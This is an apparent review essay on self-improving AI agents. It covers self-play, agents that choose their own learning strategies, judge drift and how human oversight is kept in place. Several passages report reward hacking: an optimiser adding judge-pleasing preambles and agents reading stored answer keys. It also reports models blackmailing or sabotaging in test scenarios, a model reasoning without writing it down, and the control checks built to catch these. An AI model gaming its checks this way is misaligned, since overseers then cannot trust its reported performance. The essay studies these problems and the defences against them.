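Choosing the right examples may matter more than adding many. Wang and colleagues let self-play run until their rule stopped it, then added outside questions that were new to the model but similar to those it had been getting wrong. In tests with no more than about 3,000 added questions, this raised the mathematics average by a further 2.1 points, to 55.7%, and helped more than adding random questions or ones chosen for difficulty alone. *GASP* uses human data in a related way, by picking real coding problems that the model finds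 very hard and making them goals for self-play. The software agent's engineers could do the same by looking through its failed jobs before choosing which migrations to add.

How the question writer uses the examples also matters. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) started with 175 human-written instructions and had models generate 1,000 more under various conditions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The human instructions scored 20.0. Without examples, even strong recent models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 at 12.0. Prompting that drew on the whole human set reached 29.1, while showing a few examples at a time, as R-Few does, kept variety closer to that of the human set. According to the paper, researchers have yet to study systematically how much seed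 data is needed.

It is also unclear when to use the human examples. Huang and colleagues found that mixing human problems into R-Zero's training worked better than using either source alone, but that finishing self-play before training on the human problems worked better still. With the 8B model, the second approach scored 56.8%, compared with 53.2% for the human problems alone. They suspect that mixing dilutes the good data. R-Few mixes throughout, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare this with saving the same examples until the end. Saving them might give a higher score after a short run, but it would leave nothing to keep the questions from drifting during self-play.

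## Agents that choose and revise their own learning strategies

In R-Few, the researchers decided that the model would learn from a mix of human and invented questions throughout training. An agent that chooses its own learning strategy would make this decision itself. Liu and van der Schaar consider this the least developed of the judgements a self-improving agent needs. Most systems that attempt it date from 2026, but a simulated robot attempted it much earlier.

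### A robot that decides whom to ask

In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals for a Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation Learner* (2018, first published in 2012), Nguyen and Oudeyer built a learner that has several strategies, one of which is asking a teacher. The learner is a simulated robot arm with one joint, holding a ball. Seven accelerations and their durations control each movement. It has to learn to throw the ball to any given distance and height, and to place it at any given angle. Placing is harder because the arm has to come almost to a stop.

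The robot can practise alone or request a demonstration from one of three simulated teachers. After a demonstration, it can copy the movement with small variations (mimicry) or look for its own way to get the same result (emulation). This gives it seven strategies in total. One teacher can throw and the other two can place. However, the robot misreads two of the fourteen numbers in one placing teacher's demonstrations, so copying that teacher's movements fails even though the results are worth imitating.

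The robot chooses by learning progress. It measures how close it comes to a goal before and after each bout of practice, and it gradually divides the possible goals into regions where progress differs. Each combination of a region $R$ and a strategy $\sigma$ then gets a score:

$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma) = \frac{\text{average recent progress in } R \text{ with } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)}$$

Here $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy, which Nguyen and Oudeyer set at 1 for practising alone and 2 for any strategy that involves a teacher. The robot makes 5% of its choices at random. Otherwise, it picks each combination with a probability proportional to that combination's interest minus the lowest interest of any combination. In a quarter of all choices, it also picks a goal close to the one it has done worst on.

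Suppose that the software agent applied this rule to database moves alone and had measured the following progress:

| Strategy | Gain per attempt (points) | Cost | Interest | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an engineer | 6 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Practise alone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Write notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0%, except at random |

If the engineers valued their time more highly and set its cost at 4, the first two chances would swap.

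After 8,000 movements, the robot had a lower average error than learners that moved at random, always practised alone, or always used one kind of help. Its advantage was smaller on throwing, because practising alone also worked well there. The robot rarely asked the throwing teacher about placing and rarely copied the teacher it misread, but it emulated both placing teachers about equally often. As it learned, it practised alone more and spent more of its effort on placing.

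Nobody had told the robot which teachers were useful for what, but it could measure its success exactly, by the distance between where the ball went and where it should have gone. Few agents outside a simulation have such a measure. The robot's growing independence also depended partly on an arbitrary decision to penalize getting help twice as heavily as practicing alone. Its rule for choosing strategies was fixed, so it couldn't add to its seven strategies or change how it compared them.

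### Hyperagents: an editable procedure for improvement

The system in *Hyperagents* can change its own procedure. A hyperagent is a single computer program with two parts: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. Both call a language model that doesn't change. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

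1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The parent's meta agent looks through the archive and past results, then writes a modified copy of the whole program.
3. The copy attempts a small sample of tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set.
4. If the copy runs, it joins the archive, even if its score is worse than its parent's.

The archive prevents the search from depending on the latest version alone. A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

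$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores, and $n$ is the number of working copies it has already produced. If the three best average 0.5, a version that scores 0.6 and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.18. A version that scores only 0.4 but has no offspring gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be tried next.

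The researchers tested hyperagents on four kinds of task, two of which use human labels. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper and is scored on its agreement with the real decisions. In olympiad grading, it is scored on its agreement with experts' grades. The other two are programming, scored with automatic tests, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, scored on how the robot then behaves.

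In one experiment, the system worked on paper review and robot rewards together for 100 rounds. Its best version then predicted 71% of new conference decisions correctly, compared with 63% for a reviewing program that people had written. The starting version scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. When the researchers kept the meta agent from changing, the median score on paper review stayed at zero. But the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system with a fixed way of generating instructions for improvement, reached 59% after the researchers adapted those instructions by hand. The difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant. An editable procedure may therefore do about as well as one that people tailor to each task, with less work for them.

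Some of the changes resemble the metacognitive evaluation that Liu and van der Schaar describe. The hyperagents added a log of their scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. In one entry, the system noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was more balanced. It planned to combine the two. It later recorded that a revision had overcorrected and now accepted 94% of papers.

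### Whether the agent learned how to improve

A higher score on paper review doesn't show that the meta agent has become better at making improvements in general. To test this, the researchers defined improvement@k, or imp@k:

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

$A$ is the starting task agent, and $S$ is the score on test tasks not used in the search. A meta agent may generate up to $k$ new task agents, and $A^*$ is the one that does best on a separate validation set. The meta agent can't modify itself during the test, so the result measures the skill it already has.

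The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, moved them to olympiad grading, and let each generate 50 new task agents. They also transferred each part of the hyperagent separately, replacing the other part with its original version. The table shows the results of five runs.

| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
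| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine brought a median benefit of zero. This is good evidence that the hyperagents had learned something about improvement that was not specific to reviewing papers.

How much they had learned is less clear. The starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, and a grading prompt written by people scores 0.67 on the same test. A meta agent that had only learned to read the results and fix the format error could have gained much of the 0.62. The original meta agent usually failed to do even this in 50 attempts, so the skill is real, but it may be narrower than a gain of that size implies. The advantage also shrank over time. After hyperagents had modified themselves for 200 rounds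 of grading, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, not a significant difference.

People kept control of the tasks, the scoring, the language model, the number of rounds and, except in a preliminary experiment, the selection of parents. They kept the scoring fixed partly to stop the agents from gaming it, so a hyperagent could change how it learned but not what counted as success. In paper review and grading, human labels defined success in every round. People also ran all generated code in a restricted environment without general internet access.

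### Skill∞: a stricter test of progress

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the improvement procedure as instructions in ordinary language, so changes to it are easy to read. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when it thinks they will help. A meta-skill is a skill for improving other skills. An agent following it studies failed attempts, writes one or two revised versions of a skill, tests them, has a separate reviewer check them, and decides which version to keep. The agent can apply the same procedure to the meta-skill itself, whose score is the average gain in the skills it helps improve.

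The most informative change was to the rule for ties, where a revised skill scores the same as the old one. The original meta-skill allowed the agent to accept a tied revision if it addressed a known failure. While reviewing its earlier work on a program for exporting parts of a 3D scene, the agent found that it had accepted two revisions in a row although the same geometry error remained. It rewrote the rule to require progress on the failure in the test run. With the final meta-skill, the agent accepted 54% of tied revisions, compared with 83% before.

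The software agent could make the same mistake by accepting a new note about date formats because the note mentions the right problem, even though the agent's next migration gets the dates wrong again. The new rule makes the agent check the dates in the migration.

Agents running GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of trials on 83 varied tasks when they used skills from the refined meta-skill, compared with 55.9% with skills from the original meta-skill, 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skill. Tao and colleagues credit the stricter standard of evidence for the gain over the original meta-skill, but they didn't test that rule separately from the other changes. That gain amounts to about four tasks, and results were slightly worse in three of the eight subject areas. The 83 tasks also seem to include the 3D export task, which was used in refining the meta-skill.

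As in Hyperagents, the agent could rewrite almost every step, including its own review, but could not change the scoring. Tao and colleagues point out that the method therefore suits only tasks with a reliable automatic check.

### RSIFlow: choosing what to change

In *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a meta-agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reads a record of a task agent's failures and chooses one of three kinds of improvement. It can retrain the task agent's language model, which Hyperagents and Skill∞ do not do. It can revise the harness, the software around the model that contains its prompts, memory, tools and planning rules. It can also have the task agent revise its answers, such as a faulty program. The meta-agent keeps the first valid change that raises the score on the training tasks, then writes down what it has learned for later rounds.

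In a five-round example with the small model Qwen3-4B, the meta-agent first changed the harness to check the format of answers, then to verify claims that a task was finished. When semantic errors remained, it retrained the model on successful attempts for two rounds, then turned to revising answers in the last round. The average test score rose from 32.2% after the first round to 51.2% after the fifth.

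The table shows how scores changed when Zhang and colleagues removed the choice or stopped the meta-agent from learning. The scores are averages over programming, tool use and questions that require a search.

| What the meta-agent could do | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained task agent) | 37.5 |
| Always retrain the model, and learn from experience | 42.4 |
| Always revise answers, and learn from experience | 45.2 |
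| Always change the harness, and learn from experience | 47.1 |
| Choose freely, without learning from experience | 45.5 |
| Choose freely, and learn from experience | 51.2 |

Free choice helped, but without learning it did worse than always changing the harness with learning. (The untrained agent's 37.5% is higher than the score after the first round in the example, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.)

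Experience seems to have improved the meta-agent's execution of a strategy as much as its choice of one. Zhang and colleagues gave the same untrained task agent to an early and a late version of the meta-agent. Both chose to change the harness, but the programming score rose to 68.9% with the late version and only 48.3% with the early one. The strength of the underlying model also mattered. On one programming test, the gain was 24 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the meta-agent, 12 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

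One weakness of RSIFlow is that its meta-agent carries out only the strategy it has chosen in each round and accepts any gain. If retraining raises the score by two points, the meta-agent doesn't test whether better notes would have raised it by ten. The robot avoids this problem by keeping a separate record of progress for each strategy and occasionally trying one at random, so it can detect when the best strategy is one it has rarely used.

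### Searching without test scores

Measuring progress takes a lot of computation. A 100-round Hyperagents run used about 84 million tokens (words or word fragments), 60% of them to evaluate new versions. Two later systems skip this evaluation during self-improvement, and their developers test only the finished agents.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) had a programming agent edit a copy of its own code. The edited copy then became the next editor and read the records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, commands and errors. The idea is that an agent editing its own code uses the same abilities as in other programming, so the difficulties it meets point to useful improvements. For example, when the output of a long record was cut off, one agent built a text-search tool that limits how much it prints.

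Each search ran for ten generations along two lines of descent. The "capability" line was instructed to build tools for things the agent couldn't do, and the "adaptive" line was instructed to get better at changing course when a plan failed. Each line had access to the other's records. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks that the initial and final agents solved.

| Model family and agent | SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) |
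|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, initial | 75.0 | 53.3 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6, capability | 77.5 | 60.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6, adaptive | 75.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4, initial | 81.7 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4, capability | 86.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4, adaptive | 86.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve results are improvements, though some are by only one to three tasks. The DeepSeek search produced results similar to those of two searches that used test scores, and it cost $4.03, about half as much.

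Yang and colleagues then checked where the gains came from. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, agents that couldn't read earlier records averaged 83.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method. The average was also 83.8% when the initial agent did all the editing. With GPT, these restrictions lowered scores by about two points, or two to three tasks. The improved code also worked unchanged with the other model family. The agents used their new text-search tools on 9% of the benchmark tasks with GPT and 24% with DeepSeek. But the GPT agents never used a tool they had built for reading records of editing sessions, even though several generations had refined it. Some of the effort had gone into making self-improvement easier without making the agent better at its work.

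*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes comparing alternatives more. In each generation, the system, ELITE, proposes several improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of the current agent. A language model then reads the code, decides which changes overlap, conflict or work well together, and writes a new agent that combines the compatible ones. Fixed checks test whether the new agent runs and can call its tools, and if it fails, ELITE keeps the old agent.

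On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3%, differences of less than two tasks. Both needed task scores throughout and took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long, respectively. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks for working code, performance collapsed, so the system still needed an outside check, but that check didn't have to measure how good the agent was.

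These results make test scores look less necessary than the other systems suggest, at least for programming agents. A language model already has a good deal of knowledge about what makes a useful programming tool, and a program that doesn't run is easy to detect. *Hyperagents* gives a reason to doubt that this would hold in other fields: getting better at writing poetry need not make an agent better at editing its own code. Getting better at editing its code may not improve its poetry either. A search without scores also can't detect when a plausible change has made the agent worse. If the software agent added a tool that made its migrations less reliable, the engineers would find out only when they tested it.

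### Human labels for learning strategies

None of these systems learned from people's judgements of which learning strategy suits a task, the kind of seed label that Liu and van der Schaar propose. The robot and RSIFlow rely on measured gains, and the human labels in Hyperagents concern papers and proofs rather than learning strategies. Yang and colleagues came closest when they used the records of trial searches to refine the agents' instructions, but this improved the prompt without giving the agents examples to learn from.

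Such labels would be hard to collect because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Inspecting an agent that learned from notes doesn't show whether it would have learned more from exercises. Engineers can copy the agent, train each copy differently and compare the results, but every comparison then requires several periods of learning. Skill∞, for example, processed about 98 million tokens of input to try four revisions of its meta-skill. A single comparison can also be misleading because results vary between runs. In Hyperagents, the gain from transferring only the task agent ranged from zero to 0.56 across five runs.

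People's opinions about which strategy is best would take less effort to collect, but they could easily be wrong because people don't learn the way the agent does. An expert watching the two teachers who showed the robot how to place objects would have recommended copying either one, since their demonstrations were equally good. But the robot was misreading one of them, which was apparent only from its own lack of progress. The best strategy also changes as the agent learns. The robot, for example, came to need its teachers less.

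Human opinions might be more practical as starting estimates in a rule like Nguyen and Oudeyer's. The engineers could tell the software agent that asking for help is probably the fastest way to learn database moves, and the agent would lower that estimate if the help brought little progress. They could also control how often the agent interrupts them by setting the cost term themselves. But the agent needs a reliable measure of progress to correct the estimates, and it has one for database moves but not for its guide for new engineers.

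## Drift after the handover and ways to keep human supervision in force

An agent without a reliable measure of progress may have to depend on another model's opinion of its work, and it can improve that opinion without doing better work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checks business documents against company policy. The agent decides whether a clause breaks the policy, quotes the offending words and explains the problem. Human contract reviewers had already done the same for each clause. A program could compare the agent's decision and quotation with theirs, but a correct explanation can take many forms, so a language-model judge decided whether the agent's explanation meant the same thing as the reviewers'.

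Another model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the agent's scores. It found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

Some of the new passes that came with the preamble may have been deserved, because in another case the judge had failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase. But an agent that saw only the judge's score would have recorded a large improvement in its work.

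### Tuning the judge

An obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this with a different judge, which rated the code in 54 repositories (folders of source code) from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average labeled the other 39. Wahi admits that this puts a model in the position the paper warns against, but the alternative was no benchmark.

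The judge was too lenient. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that never released memory and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave the service 1. It also praised code that silently discarded every error, calling this defensive. Over six rounds, Wahi tried to correct such mistakes by changing the judge's instructions.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement with the labels (%) | Average error (points) |
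|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9 | 0.57 |

The first four changes concerned what the judge should value, and none raised exact agreement above its starting level. The last change kept the same rubric but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Previously, the model gave a score first and then produced reasons to fit it.

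Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice. The evidence is thin, because each round ran only once and the final judge matched the labels on 28 repositories, just three more than the original judge. The final judge matched 80% of the labels on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set. This drop suggests that the tuning fitted those 15 too closely, although part of it may come from the switch to a model's labels.

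### Fixed checks around the judge

Wahi therefore reduced the judge's authority. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a change to the agent's instructions, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the change, subject to five layers of fixed checks. The other three models cannot apply changes themselves.

1. The agent under test works in a sealed environment. In earlier tests, agents had found stored answer keys and scored 100% on a set of contracts, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment.
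2. The three advisers start each round without memories of the last one and see only what the coordinator gives them.
3. A program rejects any draft that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to use forbidden tools or breaks the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule it.
4. The coordinator hides some test cases from the advisers and watches whether scores on them rise along with the others. It also reverses any change that lowers the score on the visible cases.
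5. Each set of tests includes a case whose required answer no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from a faulty test that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The agents that had read the answer key passed it.

Over about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had satisfied both the program and the Teacher but made the agent worse, in one case cutting its score from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing used nearly all the computation. In one run with 100 cases, testing took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures and drafting and reviewing the change took about 15,000.

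These checks offer only weak protection against the preamble. If the same judge scores the hidden cases, wording that raises its scores on the visible cases will raise them on the hidden ones too. The Teacher might object, but it is also a language model, and the drafts it reads are written to get its approval. Wahi lists a judge that requires particular phrases among the problems that no fixed check solves. On the largest set of tests, scores rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, which Wahi considers good evidence of real improvement. But a model judged both groups, and there were only 19 hidden cases, so a rise of 10.5 points is a gain of two cases.

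### How a model confirms its own mistakes

Errors can also build up when nothing is exploiting the judge, particularly if the same model does the work and judges it, because it may repeat its mistakes when it checks. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured this effect in models that learn from agreement among their own answers. They define the reward error as the average difference between the reward each answer received, $r_i$, and the reward it would have received from a correct key, $r_i^*$:

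$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|$$

$G$ is the number of answers to a question. Under a majority vote, the most common answer scores 1 and any other scores 0. A softer rule scores each answer by the share of answers that agree with it. The table applies both rules to three sets of ten answers.

| The model's ten answers | Reward error, majority vote | Reward error, softer rule |
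|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, 3 giving the same wrong answer | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 correct, 4 giving the same wrong answer, 3 other wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 correct, 7 giving the same wrong answer | 1 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the vote rewards every wrong answer and no correct one. The reward is therefore least accurate when the model is confidently wrong, and training on it makes the model even more confident. The softer rule reduces the error but still gives the wrong answer a higher reward than the right one.

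Tan and colleagues tested which reward errors do the most damage by training a small model on arithmetic and corrupting the rewards from an answer key in controlled ways. Larger errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from correct ones. Models that rewarded themselves drifted towards rewarding wrong answers. A language-model judge weakened the overall link between reward and confidence, but the link could remain strong for wrong answers.

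Their remedy pools the answers of several models, so that no single model's confidence decides the reward. It performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method they tested and came within 3.6% of training with an answer key. Developers have to train several models, although they can merge them into one afterwards. The method also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, like the blind spot in the olympiad jury's grading.

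*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) argues mathematically that an agent can expect to improve if the random errors in producing and checking answers are together small enough compared with the useful signal. A loop that doesn't meet this condition may still improve. When one model produces and checks answers in the same way, its checking is about as noisy as its answers, and self-correction typically stalls. Chojecki therefore advises developers to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator.

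### A rising score and falling performance

Even an error-free check can mislead an agent if it measures only part of what people want. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a sequence of updates to a program that has $2k$ tasks. A timed test counts only the tasks the program completes within a time limit, while the true score also includes tasks it completes later.

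At first, the program completes every task correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes one task fast and causes the program to fail another that it used to complete slowly. After $i$ updates, the timed score is $i$ and the true score is $2k-i$. With $k=3$, there are six tasks:

| Updates | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
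| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every update raises the timed score, so the test accepts all three, and the program ends up failing half of its tasks. The software agent could decline in this way if its test stopped each migration after an hour, because giving up on large databases that need two hours would not lower its score. Moser and colleagues constructed the sequence deliberately, so the proof shows that such a decline is possible but not how common it is.

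They also prove that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible programs. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then works badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Making the check partly random doesn't remove the problem. The theorem doesn't cover checks that consult people, so whether people could do better remains open.

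### When errors in selection may matter less

A loop may tolerate some mistakes in its training data. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, tested this in Blocksworld, a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. Qwen3-14B first wrote plans with lengthy reasoning, and a separate program, VAL, checked them. Salas then used 24 plans that VAL had accepted to train the same model to write plans without the reasoning. Before training, the model solved 1 of 80 new problems this way. After training, it solved between 45 and 70 across eight runs that differed only in their random seed.

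Salas then had VAL and the model each choose one plan from the same candidates for each of 24 problems. All of VAL's choices were valid, compared with 20 of the model's. In the first training run, VAL's choices led to 102 correct plans on 160 new problems, and the model's choices led to 69. This advantage did not hold up across eight new seeds. VAL's choices did clearly better with two seeds and clearly worse with one, with no clear difference in the other five. The overall success rates were 39.0% for VAL's choices and 35.8% for the model's, a gap that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.37$).

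This is counter-evidence, because it suggests that a few wrong examples need not ruin a round of training. But it doesn't show that self-selection is as good as verification. VAL had already removed the problems for which the model found no valid plan, and 13 of the remaining 24 had only one candidate. The model therefore chose between candidates on 11 problems and was right on seven. The comparison also covered only one round of training, so mistakes could not compound over several rounds.

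### Outside evidence after the handover

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement by their reliability. Formal verifiers such as Lean come first, followed by the results of running a program or test, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. The most reliable signals also cover the fewest tasks. In their survey of 1,250 papers, systems with more reliable signals tended to improve more, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

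A small amount of outside evidence may be enough to keep models revising their answers. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount they changed fell by 55% over the rounds, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. Nobody has established how much outside evidence a longer loop needs.

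People supplied that evidence in some of the earliest self-improving programs. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its results and removed rules that had drifted in useless directions. A modern agent makes too many changes for one person to inspect, so its developers have to decide where human attention is most useful.

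Fresh human labels are the most direct check on a drifting judge. Each month, engineers could grade a sample of the software agent's latest work without seeing its own grades, then compare the two sets. This would expose a trick like the preamble, because the judge's scores would rise while the engineers' scores stayed flat. Grading takes a lot of expert time, which is why Wahi had engineers' scores for only 15 repositories. People's standards can also shift, as the Duke researchers' ratings did, so the sample should include some old work.

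The labels also need checking before they enter the loop. In Wahi's system, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked some faulty clauses as acceptable because an expected phrase was missing. The agent had correctly reported missing tax clauses, but the wrong labels made this look like an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

For drift that a cheap test can't detect, Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a larger budget. If a longer test costs ten times as much as the usual one and runs every ten rounds, it doubles the total cost of testing. Running it less often saves money but lets more damage build up. In the example with six tasks, a check after the first update would find one lost task, while a check after the third would find three. Even the longer test can't detect a fault in something it doesn't measure.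 It is also an open question how much drift could occur if the agent adapted to the schedule of checks.

Experts can save time by reviewing only the cases that automatic checks leave unresolved, as DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling procedure allows. But when every model confidently makes the same mistake, the case looks resolved and never reaches an expert. To catch such mistakes, experts would also have to review a random sample of the resolved cases. If they checked 100 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

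### SAHOO's stopping rules

Another way to limit drift is to stop the loop when the agent has changed too much. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers to programming, mathematics and factual questions for up to 20 cycles. Their drift index compares the current answer with the first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

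Each $\Delta$ measures one kind of change, and the distribution term tracks the overall pattern of recent answers. Experts labeled which answers in a small calibration set had drifted substantially, and Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to these labels. The loop stops if the index passes the threshold, quality has barely changed for three cycles, the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or an answer violates all of its constraints, such as a ban on invented facts.

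Average quality rose from 67.2% to 79.5% in programming, from 68.9% to 80.5% in mathematics and from 67.8% to 70.4% on factual questions. Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas. However, Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same loop without the safeguards, so it isn't clear that the safeguards prevented anything. The loop also scored quality against reference solutions, which an agent working without labels would not have. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the size of the calibration set (18 tasks and six).

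The index measures change, which can be harmless or even desirable. It can also barely rise after a small but dangerous change. Suppose the instructions in the software agent's guide are for engineers to copy the database, check the copy and delete the original, and a revision swaps the last two steps. The vocabulary and structure would stay the same, and the meaning score would probably hardly change, so the index would stay near zero. Even an answer with an unrelated meaning gets only 0.5 on the meaning scale, which adds 0.19 to the index.

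The other rules also leave gaps. Answers to the factual questions contained 91 fabrications, but a fabrication doesn't stop the loop if the answer satisfies another constraint. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the first answer doesn't help if that answer reflects the wrong values. New kinds of task or model need recalibration with more expert labels, and a strict threshold may stop the loop while it is still making useful progress.

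### A goal no longer worth pursuing

An agent can pass all these checks and still be working on the wrong thing. Suppose the company decides to replace the database that the software agent has learned to migrate. The agent's tests remain accurate, its answers stay varied and its success rate keeps rising, but its work is losing value.

Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in. They argue that an agent can't detect it from inside the loop, because every internal measure takes the goal as given. Their evidence is scattered and indirect. For example, records of past failures helped research agents make progress on open-ended tasks, but could also keep a capable agent from abandoning an earlier approach.

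Adding more labels would not reveal the problem if they only recorded whether each migration succeeded. Somebody who knows the company's plans has to review the list of goals and be able to remove one. The review takes little computing time, but people can also become attached to an outdated goal, especially when the scores are still improving.

### Whether taught judgement carries over

People can supervise only a sample of an agent's work, so its judgement has to carry over to situations they haven't labelled. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well ethical behaviour carries over in this way. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

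Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios like those in the test lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked equally well with far less text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training only on good behavior in test-like scenarios had not improved the results of separate audits.

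The misconduct rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice, and it was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the scenario examples with the preference model that Anthropic used in training, which worked even worse than using a prompted judge. They think the preference model was poor at judging good behaviour in this kind of situation. A judge trained on one set of preferences may therefore need new labels when the agent starts a new kind of work.

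The reasons a model learns for its preferences can also determine how those preferences generalise. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two copies of a model learned identical preferences among cheeses. One had first read documents attributing the preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents attributing them to affordability. The first then leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The researchers hadn't tested whether such effects survive reinforcement learning.

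Neither study tested whether a model had become better at grading its own work, so their evidence about the handover is indirect. They suggest, however, that engineers should explain their seed labels. If engineers only label a migration plan as rejected, the software agent could learn just to avoid the command used in it. An explanation that the plan deletes data before anyone has checked the copy could help the agent recognise the same danger in other plans.

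The engineers would then have to check whether the agent had learned the principle, and reading its explanations may not be enough. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, and is also studying how training generalises. Until such monitors are reliable, the engineers could give the agent unfamiliar databases and see whether its plans keep the data safe.
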